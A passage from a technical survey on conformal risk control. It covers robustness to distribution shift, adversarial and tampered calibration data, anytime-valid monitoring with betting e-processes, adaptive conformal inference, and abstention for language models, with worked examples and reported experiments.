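$$\hat R_\rho(\lambda) = \max_{Q:\,W_2(\hat P_n, Q)\le\rho} \mathbb{E}_Q\big[L(Y,\mathcal{T}_\lambda(X))\big],$$

takes the place of the upper confidence bound, and calibration picks the smallest $\lambda$ for which it is at most $\alpha$. The idea of a ball around the sample comes from optimization. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, used it for problems such as choosing a portfolio, and showed that the search over infinitely many distributions often reduces to a finite convex problem.

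The worst-case risk is easy to calculate when the prediction set is an interval $f(x) \pm \lambda$, the loss is 1 for an answer outside it and 0 otherwise, and only the answers may move. Their mean squared movement can be at most $\rho^2$. Moving an answer from a distance $r < \lambda$ from the prediction to the edge of its interval adds $(\lambda - r)^2/n$ to this mean, so the worst shift moves the answers nearest the edge first. Suppose there are 100 calibration examples, $\lambda = 10$, four answers are already outside, and the next largest errors are 9, 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4. If $\rho^2 = 0.14$, the worst shift can push out three more answers, because (1 + 4 + 9)/100 = 0.14. The worst-case risk is then 7% instead of 4%.

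For other losses, or when inputs can move too, the worst-case risk is the minimum over prices $\gamma \ge 0$ of

$$\gamma\rho^2 + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \max_{x',y'}\Big\{L(y',\mathcal{T}_\lambda(x')) - \gamma\big(\|x_i-x'\|^2 + \|y_i-y'\|^2\big)\Big\}.$$

The inner maximum is hard to find for most models, so Iutzeler and Mazoyer also use a smoothed version that gradient methods can solve approximately.

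### Why the radius has two parts

Even without a shift, a finite sample differs from the distribution it came from. Let $\rho_n$ be a radius such that the ball of that radius around the sample contains the source distribution with probability at least $1-\delta$. If the target is within distance $s$ of the source, it is then within $\rho_n + s$ of the sample. Iutzeler and Mazoyer's theorem therefore guarantees a target risk of at most $\alpha$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if $\rho \ge \rho_n + s$. The theorem requires i.i.d. calibration data, a bounded loss, and data in which extreme values are very rare.

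When the ball contains the target, the worst-case risk is a valid bound for every $\lambda$ and every model at once. One can therefore train and calibrate on the same data, which ordinary RCPS doesn't allow. Iutzeler and Mazoyer tried this with 200 simulated examples and a polynomial model. Joint training lowered both the bound and the test risk at every interval width, but the fitted curve could differ greatly from an ordinary fit and predict poorly.

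The weak point is the radius $\rho_n$, which depends on unknown constants and, in $d > 4$ dimensions, shrinks only like $n^{-1/d}$. With five input variables and one answer ($d = 6$), halving it takes 64 times as many examples. Iutzeler and Mazoyer instead used a radius proportional to $1/\sqrt n$. This often works well in practice but is unproven for losses that jump from 0 to 1, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover their experiments.

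### A test on simulated data

The simulated data had five input variables. In each of 100 runs, Iutzeler and Mazoyer trained a linear model on 500 examples, calibrated it on 250 and tested it on 250, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$. The worst-case method reached adequate coverage with narrower intervals than Hoeffding's bound or a Bernstein bound, which adapts to the variance.

Hoeffding's bound and the Bernstein bound are both weak competitors for 0/1 losses. At these settings, Hoeffding's allows 5 errors in 250 and the Bernstein bound 8, while the exact binomial bound, which they didn't test, allows 16. If the prediction errors are normal with a standard deviation of 20, the noise level in the simulation, the worst-case bound at their radius of 0.894 allows about 12. In that case the exact bound, which comes with a guarantee, would have given narrower intervals than the worst-case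 bound.

To simulate a shift, they added noise to the test inputs and put the resulting distance at 0.612. Adding 0.894 for sampling error gives a required radius of about 1.5. A radius of 0.5 gave too little coverage even without the shift, and a radius of 1 gave enough before the shift but not after it. A radius of 2 gave enough in both cases. The Hoeffding and Bernstein intervals also gave enough coverage after the shift, but only because they were so wide.

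These results support the theory less than they appear to. 0.612 is the root-mean-square size of the added noise, which is only an upper limit on the distance, since another pairing may give a smaller value. More importantly, the radius of 0.894 comes from the bound for shifts that change only the answers, while this shift changes the inputs. The experiment shows that a larger radius protects against a mild shift, but it doesn't confirm the formula for choosing the radius.

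### Moved examples and reweighted examples

Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, had already used a worst-case approach with a different kind of ball. They measure shift by an f-divergence, which depends on how much more or less likely each outcome has become. An example is the chi-squared divergence $D = \mathbb{E}_P[(w-1)^2]$, where $w$ is the importance weight. For a loss between 0 and 1, the change in risk is the source average of $(w-1)L$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

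$$R_Q \le R_P + \sqrt{D\,R_P(1-R_P)}.$$

In the earlier example where hard inputs rose from 10% to 50%, $D$ is 1.78 and the limit is 0.486, about as loose as the limits from total variation and the largest weight.

The formula converts the size of the permitted shift into a stricter risk level for calibration. To keep the target risk below 0.1 whenever $D \le 0.01$, one calibrates at 0.074, and whenever $D \le 1$, at 0.0085. Ordinary RCPS calibration at the stricter level then gives a high-probability guarantee. The usual confidence bound already accounts for sampling error, so no $\rho_n$ is needed. For missed answers, Cauchois and colleagues proved a corresponding guarantee that holds on average over calibration sets.

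The two balls contain very different shifts. Suppose that 90% of a scanner's readings are exactly 0 and 10% are exactly 10.

| Change | Wasserstein distance | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Every reading rises by 0.1 | 0.1 | infinite |
| The share of 10s rises from 10% to 20% | 3.2 | 0.11 |

A small Wasserstein ball suits a scanner whose readings drift, and an f-divergence ball suits a change in the mix of patients. This contrast is weaker in practice because Cauchois and colleagues only need to limit the divergence between the distributions of the model's scores, and entirely new images can have scores similar to those of old ones.

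Cauchois and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10.1 and on ImageNetV2, a similar remake of ImageNet. Standard conformal prediction covered 88% of the CIFAR-10.1 images instead of 95%, and 80% of the ImageNetV2 images instead of 90%. The robust sets covered more on both datasets and weren't substantially larger. To choose the permitted divergence, they looked for slices of the source data with high scores and required adequate coverage on those slices too. This method is a heuristic because it assumes that future shifts will resemble the variation already in the source data.

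In another experiment, they fixed the divergence at 0.01 and shifted the inputs of nine regression datasets. Average coverage stayed above the target on five datasets where the standard method had failed. The theorem doesn't explain this success, because the measured divergences on those five ranged from 0.02 to 3.65, all above 0.01. A worst-case limit often still works under shifts larger than the permitted one, because real shifts rarely concentrate on the errors.

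*Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) criticises the method for not distinguishing a change in the inputs from a change in the labels for a given input. Handling them separately can give smaller sets. For example, if unlabelled target inputs are available, reweighting can correct for the change in inputs, and the worst-case allowance has to cover only the change in labels.

### Moving the scores instead of the data

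Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, avoid the problem of many dimensions by working with one-dimensional scores. If no score rises by more than $\eta$ between source and target, calibrating a PAC prediction set in the usual way and adding $\eta$ to the threshold keeps the high-probability guarantee. They also consider a Wasserstein radius for the sampling error, but certifying it requires a known lower bound on the density of the scores, and tuning it instead loses the guarantee.

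A limit on every score is fragile, because a single badly corrupted image can break it. Long and colleagues therefore also use a Lévy–Prokhorov ball, in which every score may move by $\eta$ and a share $\kappa$ of them may move anywhere. The threshold becomes

$$\text{Quantile}_{\,1-\alpha+\kappa+\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/(2n)}} + \eta.$$

They calibrated an ImageNet classifier on 1,000 clean photographs and tested it on corrupted ones, with $\alpha = \delta = 0.1$. The results for the mildest motion blur, over 200 trials, were:

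| Method | Mean coverage | Trials with at least 90% coverage | Median set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 87.4% | 1.5% | 1.8 |
| $\eta = 0.008$ | 94.8% | 100% | 4.4 |
| $\eta = 0.002$, $\kappa = 0.02$, guarantee on average | 90.7% | 74.5% | 2.5 |
| $\eta = 0.002$, $\kappa = 0.02$, high-probability guarantee | 96.0% | 100% | 6.8 |

The sets are small enough to use, but Long and colleagues chose $\eta = 0.002$ and $\kappa = 0.02$ so that the average version would reach 90% coverage at the mildest severity. Someone facing an unknown corruption cannot test parameter values this way. The high-probability version met its target at the two mildest of five severities, then failed increasingly as severity rose. Without a correction, coverage fell to 50% under the strongest Gaussian noise.

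Adding to the threshold is also risky when the score has a maximum. These scores are 1 minus the probability of a label, so a threshold above 1 puts all 1,000 labels in the prediction set. This happened in 3% of trials with $\eta = 0.008$, and in 34% when Long and colleagues combined the Lévy–Prokhorov ball with a Wasserstein radius for sampling error.

Distances in metres have no such maximum. In another test, a simple model predicted where vehicles would be in six seconds, and the prediction set was a circle around the predicted position. Calibrated on vehicles driving straight, the circles had a radius of 20.3 metres and contained only 67% of turning vehicles. With the high-probability threshold and $\eta = 8$ metres, the radius grew to 31.1 metres and coverage to 92%. This $\eta$ was too small, because the 90th percentile of the error was 20.2 metres for straight driving and 29.7 for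 turning, so some scores must have moved by at least 9.5 metres. The threshold's margin for sampling error made up the difference.

To use a limit on how far the data shift instead, one has to know how strongly the scores react to changes in the data. *When Environments Shift* (2026), on safe planning for robots, converts a limit on the data into a limit on the scores when the score is a prediction error divided by a scale. Dividing by the scale multiplies a Wasserstein error in the distribution of prediction errors by at most one over the smallest scale. The same conversion gives a much looser limit for images, because a neural network's output can change sharply after a tiny change in its input.

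### Attacks on the inputs

An attacker can exploit that sensitivity by choosing the most harmful small change to each input. Bates and colleagues proposed a risk for this case:

$$R^{\text{rob}}(\mathcal{T}) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{x'\in B_\epsilon(X)} L(Y,\mathcal{T}(x'))\Big].$$

For an image, $B_\epsilon(X)$ contains every version in which each pixel value differs from the original by at most $\epsilon$. Each calibration example contributes the worst loss in its own ball. These worst losses are still i.i.d. and never rise as the sets grow, so the RCPS proof applies unchanged. Each example has its own limit, so the opponent can't change one example less in order to change another more, as it could in the Wasserstein ball of Iutzeler and Mazoyer.

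Bates and colleagues left open how to compute the worst case. A search that misses the worst image gives a calibration loss that is too low, and the guarantee then covers only attacks that do no more damage than those the search found. Ignoring the attack is worse, because coverage can fall to zero if the attack drives the predicted probability of the true class close to zero, as *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) points out. The attacked ImageNet photographs in the reweighting experiments were an easier case, because the network had already trained on unlabelled attacked images.

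Calibrating on attacked inputs is an alternative that takes less computation. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) studies what happens when the attack during use differs in strength from the one used for calibration. Its approximate bound on the coverage error grows as the attack during use gets stronger and shrinks as the calibration attack gets stronger. A user can therefore allow for a stronger attack by calibrating on one, but still has to guess how strong it will be.

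### Tampered calibration data

An attacker may also falsify the calibration data. Suppose that the attacker alters at most $k$ of $n$ losses between 0 and 1. Each alteration changes the average by at most $1/n$, so the true calibration average is at most the observed average plus $k/n$. With Hoeffding's inequality, the corrected bound is

$$\hat R^+(\lambda) = \hat R_{\text{observed}}(\lambda) + \frac kn + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

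The corrected bound is at least as large as the bound from the untouched data at every $\lambda$, so the RCPS guarantee holds even if the attacker sees all the data first. The same correction works for the Hoeffding–Bentkus and exact binomial bounds, which depend only on the average loss. It doesn't work for the WSR bound, which also depends on the order and spread of the losses.

With 1,000 examples and $\alpha = \delta = 0.1$, the observed average normally has to be below 0.066. If the attacker may have altered 10 losses, the limit falls to 0.056, and with 50 it falls to 0.016. With 67 or more, no observed average is low enough and the procedure returns the largest set. With 35 examples, even the exact binomial bound allows no errors, so a single altered loss is too many.

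Other kinds of tampering do less damage. If the attacker adds 50 fake examples to 950 real ones, the real losses can't sum to more than the observed total. An observed average of 0.06 then means a real average of at most 60/950 = 0.063, compared with 0.11 if the attacker had altered 50 losses of their choice. A dishonest hospital that supplies 100 of 1,000 examples and can falsify only its own is similarly limited. If all the hospitals serve the same population, the other 900 examples are still a random sample, and the limit on the observed average falls only from 0.066 to 0.058, whereas an attacker who could alter any 100 losses would make calibration impossible.

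*Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* (2026) considers such dishonest participants when several organisations calibrate together. Reporting scores near zero makes the sets too small, while reporting the highest possible scores makes them too large to be useful. The corrected bound does not prevent the sets from becoming too large.

Accidental contamination is milder. *Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination* (2024) assumes that a random share $\epsilon$ of calibration scores comes from another distribution. The usual guarantee then holds for the contaminated mixture but not for clean test cases. If the risk on the mixture is at most $\alpha$, the risk on clean cases is at most $\alpha/(1-\epsilon)$. With 5% contamination and $\alpha = 0.1$, this bound is about 0.105.

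Scholten and Günnemann (2024), in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, protect individual prediction sets instead of the average risk. They divide the calibration data into separate parts, calibrate on each, and include a label only if enough of the resulting sets contain it. An added, deleted or relabelled example affects only one part, so an attacker has to tamper with several parts to change whether a label is included. They treat the training data the same way, training a separate classifier on each part. Their guarantee gives the number of changes a given prediction set can withstand before an attacker can add or remove a label.

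### Is the radius only a guess?

The main objection to worst-case calibration is that source data can't show whether the permitted shift is large enough. Long and colleagues acknowledge that all the methods they compare need the size of the shift as an input. They leave open the problem of estimating it and allowing for the estimation error. Iutzeler and Mazoyer suggest tuning the radius on held-out data, but warn that this can be too optimistic for an unknown shift unless some of the data come from the target.

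*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) gives the usual defence of robust models, that they are more "honest" because they acknowledge uncertainty about the distribution. This is a fair point against ordinary calibration, which in effect assumes no shift. A stated limit also lets a user calculate how much shift a given set of intervals can tolerate. In the example with 100 answers and $\lambda = 10$, the worst-case risk reaches 10% when the opponent has moved six more answers outside their intervals, at a transport cost of 0.91. The intervals therefore tolerate a radius of about 0.95, part of which has to cover sampling error.

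But being open about the number helps only if somebody can judge it. An engineer may be able to judge 8 metres of extra prediction error, and a hospital may know how many records an outsider could have altered. A Wasserstein radius for patient data is much harder to judge, because it changes when somebody records height in centimetres instead of metres.

Even a limit in familiar units can be badly wrong. In the driving data, moving from Boston to Singapore changed the 90th percentile of the error by 0.2 metres, while moving from straight driving to turning changed it by 9.5 metres. The size of the change could not have been predicted from the calibration data alone, but it could have been estimated with a modest number of labelled trajectories from the target.

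## A deployed model observed over time: updating and monitoring the guarantee

For many deployed models, the true labels become available during normal use. A biopsy confirms or refutes a diagnosis within days, and a price forecast can be checked against the real price the next morning. The model's owner can use these labels to shrink the prediction sets as evidence accumulates, or to detect a rise in risk. The ordinary RCPS guarantee supports neither use, because it covers one calibration set whose size was fixed beforehand.

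### Recalibrating every day

Suppose a hospital collects a fresh calibration set each day and calibrates at $\delta = 0.1$. Each day's sets may exceed the risk level with probability up to 0.1, so the guarantee allows an average of about 36 such days a year. If the days are independent, a year with no failures can be practically impossible.

More often, a hospital would add each day's labels to one growing set. Failures then come in runs, because today's data include yesterday's, but they still accumulate. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* shows that the usual safety margins, which shrink like $1/\sqrt n$ or faster, are too small at infinitely many sample sizes with probability 1. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, which states that an average of $n$ independent losses keeps straying from its mean by amounts of order $\sqrt{\log\log n / n}$.

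A crude remedy is to split $\delta$ over the days. With Hoeffding's bound, dividing $\delta$ by 365 makes the margin 1.9 times as wide. If monitoring has no end date, the hospital could give day $t$ the share $6\delta/(\pi^2 t^2)$, since these shares add up to $\delta$, but the margin would be 2.5 times as wide by day 365. Splitting $\delta$ is wasteful because it treats failures on neighbouring days as if they never coincided.

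### Betting against the claim that the risk is acceptable

The WSR bound treats calibration as a betting game over a fixed number of examples, but the game can also go on for as long as labels arrive. This time the gambler bets against the claim that the risk is at most $\alpha$, so high losses make the capital grow. After $t$ cases the capital, which again starts at 1, is

$$\mathcal{K}_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t}\big\{1 + \nu_i\,(L_i - \alpha)\big\},$$

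where each stake $\nu_i$ lies between 0 and $1/\alpha$ and depends only on earlier losses. With losses of 0 and 1, $\alpha = 0.1$ and a constant stake of 2, an error multiplies the capital by 2.8 and a correct answer multiplies it by 0.8. A short run might look like this:

| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error? | no | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Capital | 0.80 | 2.24 | 1.79 | 1.43 | 4.01 | 11.24 |

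At $\delta = 0.1$, the gambler rejects the claim when the capital reaches $1/\delta = 10$, which happens here at the sixth case.

If the true risk is exactly 0.1, the expected multiplier is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, and if the risk is lower, the expected multiplier is below 1. A gambler who starts such a game with a capital of 1 therefore can't expect to leave with more than 1, whatever rule decides when to stop. Suppose the gambler stops as soon as the capital reaches 10, and let $p$ be the probability that this ever happens. The expected final capital is then at least $10p$, and since it can't exceed 1, $p$ is at most 0.1. This argument is the core of Ville's inequality. The bound holds however long the monitoring continues, so the hospital can check the capital after every patient without weakening it.

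Statisticians call the capital an e-process. The term also covers any non-negative process that, when the claim is true, never exceeds the capital in such a game.

### Prediction sets that stay valid while they shrink

Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro (2024), in *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets*, use e-processes to strengthen the RCPS guarantee to

$$\mathbb{P}\big(R(\mathcal{T}_{\hat\lambda_t}) \le \alpha \text{ for all } t\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

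For every value of $\lambda$, a gambler now bets that the risk is below $\alpha$ instead of above it, as in the WSR bound. Each factor in the gambler's wealth becomes $1 + \nu_i\,(\alpha - L_i(\lambda))$.

The procedure starts with the largest sets. After each label, it picks the smallest $\lambda$ such that the capital is at least $1/\delta$ at every larger value. The proof follows the one for ordinary RCPS. A choice is unsafe if it is below $\lambda^*$, the smallest value whose true risk is at most $\alpha$. This can happen only if the capital at $\lambda^*$ reaches $1/\delta$, and the probability that it ever does is at most $\delta$.

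At $\alpha = \delta = 0.1$, the largest permitted stake is 1.11. With this stake, the gambler's capital grows tenfold after 22 cases without an error, the same number that the exact binomial bound needs when the data are checked only once. But a single error leaves the gambler with nothing. With a stake of 0.5, the gambler needs 48 error-free cases to reach tenfold capital but loses only 45% of the current capital with each error.

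Late labels only delay the shrinking of the prediction sets if the procedure processes cases in order of arrival and waits for each label. This requires no assumption about the delays, but if one label never arrives, the procedure can't use any later ones. Skipping missing labels is safe only if their absence is unrelated to the outcome. For example, a missed polyp may be discovered years after a correctly marked one, in which case a hospital that uses whatever labels it has would underestimate the risk. With no labels, the procedure keeps returning the full set.

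### Choosing which cases to label

Expert labels are expensive, so Xu and colleagues also let the system choose which ones to request. It requests the label for an input $x$ with probability $q(x)$. If it requests the label, it divides the loss by $q(x)$, and otherwise it counts the loss as zero. For example, a case with a labelling probability of 0.25 has its loss multiplied by four when it is labelled, so the weighted loss equals the true loss on average. This is a form of importance weighting, but here the weights are known exactly because the system sets $q(x)$ itself.

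The correction limits how much the gambler can stake. If the labelling probability can be as low as 0.1, one error can count as ten, and the largest safe stake falls from 1.11 to 0.101. The gambler then needs 230 error-free cases instead of 22. Even if the system labels only 30% of those 230 cases, it needs about 69 labels, compared with 22 when it labels every case. Selective labelling can therefore require more labels when errors are rare.

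To reduce the noise from the lottery, Xu and colleagues use the labels to correct a predicted loss, much as Qiu and colleagues did under covariate shift. They replace the loss in the bet with

$$\hat r(x) + \frac{A}{q(x)}\big(L - \hat r(x)\big),$$

where $\hat r(x)$ is the predicted loss and $A$ is 1 if the system asked for the label and 0 otherwise. A poor prediction slows the growth of the capital but leaves the guarantee intact. With a good prediction, the best labelling probability is proportional to the standard deviation of the loss given the input. A case with a 50% chance of error should get a label about five times as often as one with a 1% chance.

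Xu and colleagues tested this with $\alpha = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and a budget of labels for 30% of cases on average. They compared labelling everything, labelling at random, and two rules that favoured uncertain cases, one using estimates from a pretrained classifier and the other updating those estimates as labels came in. On simulated data and on ImageNet photographs, both rules that favoured uncertain cases reached smaller values of the size parameter for the same number of labels. Updating the estimates made little difference on ImageNet. With every rule, the risk ever exceeded $\alpha$ in fewer than 5% of runs. But they reshuffled the photographs for each run, which kept the data stable, and left changes in the distribution to future work.

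### An explicit safety margin

*Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* gives the same kind of guarantee without running a separate game for every $\lambda$. It takes the smallest $\lambda$ whose average calibration loss is at most $\alpha - \gamma_n$. For losses between 0 and 1 and $\alpha \le 1/2$, the margin at $n \ge m$ examples is

$$\gamma_n = 1.44\sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n}\left[2\log\!\left(\log_2\frac{n}{m}+1\right)+\log\frac{\pi^2}{6\delta}\right]}.$$

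The user fixes $m$ beforehand, as the sample size from which the sets should be useful. At $\alpha = \delta = 0.1$, no choice of $m$ gives anything but the largest set before 53 examples. A larger $m$ delays the first useful sets but makes the later ones smaller, because less of $\delta$ goes to small samples. For 0/1 losses, the number of errors allowed is:

| Calibration examples | Exact binomial, one look | $m = 53$ | $m = 1{,}000$ |
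|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 | none passes |
| 1,000 | 87 | 66 | 77 |
| 10,000 | 961 | 884 | 896 |

The method is asymptotically tight: the risk approaches $\alpha$ from below as labels accumulate, provided that the average calibration loss doesn't keep a large jump at any value of $\lambda$, as it could if many scores were tied. The margin shrinks like $\sqrt{\log\log n/n}$, and the paper proves that no margin fixed in advance can shrink faster and keep the guarantee. But the margin's constant is larger than necessary when losses vary little, because it allows for the largest variance that losses with mean $\alpha$ can have. A betting-based method can exploit the lower variance by increasing its bets.

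In the paper's ImageNet experiment, a modest increase in calibration examples was enough to match the set sizes of a method valid at only one sample size. Late labels have the same effect here as in the method of Xu and colleagues. If labels stop coming, the last $\hat\lambda$ remains valid as long as the distribution stays the same.

Under a shift with known importance weights, the margin depends on the sum of the squared weights. In the earlier example where hard inputs rose from 10% to 50%, the average squared weight is 2.78, and about 1,600 labels are needed, instead of 53, before any smaller set can qualify. The method covers one known shift from source to target. If the distribution changes in an unknown way during use, the guarantee no longer holds, and the method gives no warning.

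### Detecting that the risk has risen

*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) provides such a warning. It tests the claim that, at every step, the expected loss given everything observed so far is at most $\alpha$. The gambler bets against this claim as in the six-case run, and an alarm sounds when the capital reaches $1/\delta$. If the claim is true, the probability of ever getting an alarm is at most $\delta$. The losses must be bounded, but the distribution may change in any way, and successive cases may depend on one another.

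The delay in detecting a violation depends heavily on its size. With losses of 0 and 1, $\alpha = \delta = 0.1$ and the best constant stake, it takes roughly 15 labels to detect a rise in the risk to 30%, 50 labels for a rise to 20%, and 1,100 for a rise to 12%. The smallest of these violations causes the most excess errors before the alarm, about 22 more than allowed, compared with three for the largest.

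A long period of low risk can also slow detection. After 100 cases with a 5% risk, a gambler who always stakes 2 typically has about a ten-millionth of the starting capital left. If the risk then jumps to 30%, detection takes about 120 cases, instead of about 15 from the starting capital. Timans and colleagues avoid much of this delay by staking nothing while the average past loss is below $\alpha$. Betting resumes only once the average rises above $\alpha$, which happens sooner if the average covers only recent losses.

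The monitor was tested on three tasks with $\alpha = \delta = 0.1$. In the first, a growing share of house-number photographs was mixed into ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, and the system had to flag them as outliers. The second used satellite images of places whose land use changed over five years, and the third used measurements from a ship's turbine as it wore out. The table shows the number of steps between the violation and the alarm, averaged over all thresholds and 50 runs.

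| Task | All past losses | Last 50 steps | Last 50 steps, 50 labels per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outliers among photographs | 563 | 349 | 131 |
| Satellite images | 262 | 239 | 45 |
| Ship turbine | 1,416 | 394 | 284 |

The last column has the shortest delay in steps, but its 131 steps use 50 labels each, or 6,550 in total. The satellite stream simulated one image a day, so with one label per step the miss rate stayed above 10% for about eight months before the alarm. The delays also varied greatly, and on that task their standard deviation was larger than their average.

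There were no false alarms at any threshold in these runs, although the guarantee would have allowed them in one run in ten. A simpler monitor, which raised an alarm when the average of the last 50 losses exceeded 0.1, took only 77 steps on the first task, but for 71% of the thresholds it gave false alarms in more than a tenth of the runs. The betting method can also use a window of recent losses to choose the stake, because the stake may depend on the past in any way. But recomputing the capital from each new window would restart the gambler every time, and Ville's inequality would not cover all those starts together.

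Detecting a violation is weaker protection than preventing one. The sets of Xu and colleagues are safe before anybody uses them, with probability at least $1-\delta$, provided the distribution doesn't change. The monitor works under any change, but its guarantee limits only false alarms. It will eventually detect a violation that persists, but it may miss a short one, and the absence of an alarm doesn't show that the risk is acceptable. The guarantee also doesn't cover what the hospital should do after an alarm. Timans and colleagues monitor many thresholds at once, but the false-alarm bound holds for each one separately and doesn't cover switching to whichever threshold has not yet raised an alarm.

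The monitor needs a label at each step, so late labels delay the alarm, and without labels the capital never changes and the monitor cannot raise an alarm at all. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) shows that a similar monitor can process labels as they arrive if the misses are independent, the delays do not depend on the outcomes, and the gambler fixes the stake before each batch. If errors come to light faster than successes, perhaps because customers complain, the first labels to arrive overstate the risk and may cause a false alarm.

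### Adjusting the sets after every error

Another option is to let each error change the next prediction set. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, run conformal prediction at a working level $\alpha_t$ and update it after each label:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \eta\,(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t),$$

where $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the set missed the true answer and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and their step size $\eta = 0.005$, a miss lowers the level by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger, and a hit raises it by 0.0005. The level stays put on average when one set in ten misses.

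The proof takes only a few lines. If $\alpha_t$ falls below 0, the method returns every possible answer, so it can't miss and the level rises again. If $\alpha_t$ exceeds 1, the set is empty and the resulting miss pushes the level down. The level therefore stays between $-\eta$ and $1+\eta$. The sum of all the updates is the difference between the last level and the first, so it is bounded too, and dividing by $\eta T$ gives

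$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T \mathrm{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max\{\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1\}+\eta}{\eta T}.$$

This bound holds for any sequence of data, even one that an opponent chooses, with no failure probability $\delta$. With a starting level of 0.1, the bound is 18 percentage points after 1,000 steps and 1.8 after 10,000.

However, the guarantee covers only the long-run average. A system that returned every possible answer nine times out of ten and an empty set the tenth time would satisfy it without learning anything from the data. Starting from a level of 0.1, the method can also miss 23 times in a row before it must return every possible answer. A larger step size shortens such runs and tightens the bound, but makes the sets swing between too large and too small.

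Gibbs and Candès tested the adaptive method on predictions of stock-market volatility. Ordinary conformal prediction failed to cover the volatility of Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method's coverage, averaged over two-year windows, varied no more than it would if errors occurred independently 10% of the time. They highlighted four of the twelve stocks because ordinary conformal prediction clearly failed on them, but they reported that the adaptive method did well on all twelve.

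They also bounded the error at individual time steps, but under strong assumptions, including a known size of shift and a prediction model that is never refitted. Their later paper, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), says these assumptions can't be expected to hold in practice. Its method drops them and gives bounds over shorter periods. Feldman and colleagues extended the original update to other bounded losses by changing the size parameter in proportion to $L_t - \alpha$. As Timans and colleagues point out, this rule accumulates the same evidence as a monitor but uses it to adjust the sets instead of sounding an alarm.

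Late labels weaken the bound, and how much depends on the update. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) studies forecasts made $\tau$ steps ahead. Its update starts from the level used $\tau$ steps earlier, which splits the procedure into $\tau$ interleaved sequences that share no information. This makes the bound about $\tau$ times as large, so with $\tau = 10$ it is 18 percentage points after 10,000 steps instead of 1.8. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (Wang and Simeone, 2026) describes a version that keeps a single threshold and applies each correction when it arrives. A maximum delay of $d$ steps then adds only about $d/T$ to the bound after $T$ steps, or 0.1 percentage points in the same example. With either update, the delay keeps the sets wrong for longer after a sudden change.

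Wang and Simeone also consider labels that are lost because a hospital can follow only a few patients at a time. Their method decides by lottery whom to follow and for how long, and divides each correction by the probability of receiving that label. The long-run guarantee then holds on average over the lottery, even with only one patient followed at a time, though convergence is slower. In tests that included polyp images and question answering, the risk came close to the target. This correction is not available when labels go missing for unknown reasons linked to the outcome. If no labels arrive, the level stays fixed and the method is ordinary conformal prediction.

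### Giving recent examples more weight

Conformal risk control can also adapt by giving more weight to the calibration examples that are most relevant to the new case, usually the most recent ones. Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023) developed this idea in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*. The method chooses the smallest $\lambda$ for which

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i L_i(\lambda) + B}{\sum_i w_i + 1} \le \alpha,$$

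where $B$ is the largest possible loss and the weights $w_i$ lie between 0 and 1. Unlike importance weights, these don't have to describe the shift correctly. The user fixes them without looking at the data, and the guarantee includes a penalty for whatever mismatch remains:

$$\mathbb{E}[L_{n+1}] \le \alpha + B\sum_i \tilde w_i D_i, \qquad \tilde w_i = \frac{w_i}{1+\sum_j w_j}.$$

$D_i$ measures how much the joint distribution of the data would change, in total variation, if example $i$ and the new case were swapped. It is zero for exchangeable data. For independent examples, it is at most twice the total variation distance between the distributions of example $i$ and the new case.

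Suppose the distribution drifts by 0.0001 in total variation with each new case, and losses lie between 0 and 1. With 1,000 equally weighted examples, the penalty can reach 0.1, which raises a risk bound of 0.1 to 0.2. If each example instead has 99% of the weight of the next newer one, the penalty is at most about 0.02. However, the weighted average is noisier, about as variable as an ordinary average of 200 examples.

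A sudden change is harder to handle. If the distribution jumps by 0.5, the penalty can be as high as 0.74 at first, and it takes about 230 new labels to bring it down to 0.07. The user can't calculate the penalty in practice because the distances are unknown. As in ordinary conformal risk control, the guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets.

If labels arrive 50 cases late, the newest labeled case is 50 cases old, and the penalty in the drifting example rises from 0.02 to 0.03. If labels stop arriving, the penalty grows with every new case, but the prediction sets stay the same size.

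## Language models after a change of prompt or dataset: when the guarantee fails

The people who run a language model often cause the distribution shift themselves when they rewrite the prompt, switch to a newer version of the model, or open the system to a new kind of question. Any of these changes can invalidate a guarantee they obtained earlier.

### Answering only when confident

In most applications of risk control to language models, the system either gives one answer or abstains, rather than returning a set of candidates. It computes a confidence score for each answer, such as the probability the model assigns to its chosen option in a multiple-choice question, and answers only if the score reaches a threshold set by calibration. The loss is usually 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

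The effective risk is the average of this loss over all questions, with abstentions counted as zero. The emitted risk is the average over answered questions only. If a system answers 40 questions out of 100 and gets 8 wrong, its effective risk is 8% and its emitted risk is 20%. Users see only the answers, so they usually care about the emitted risk.

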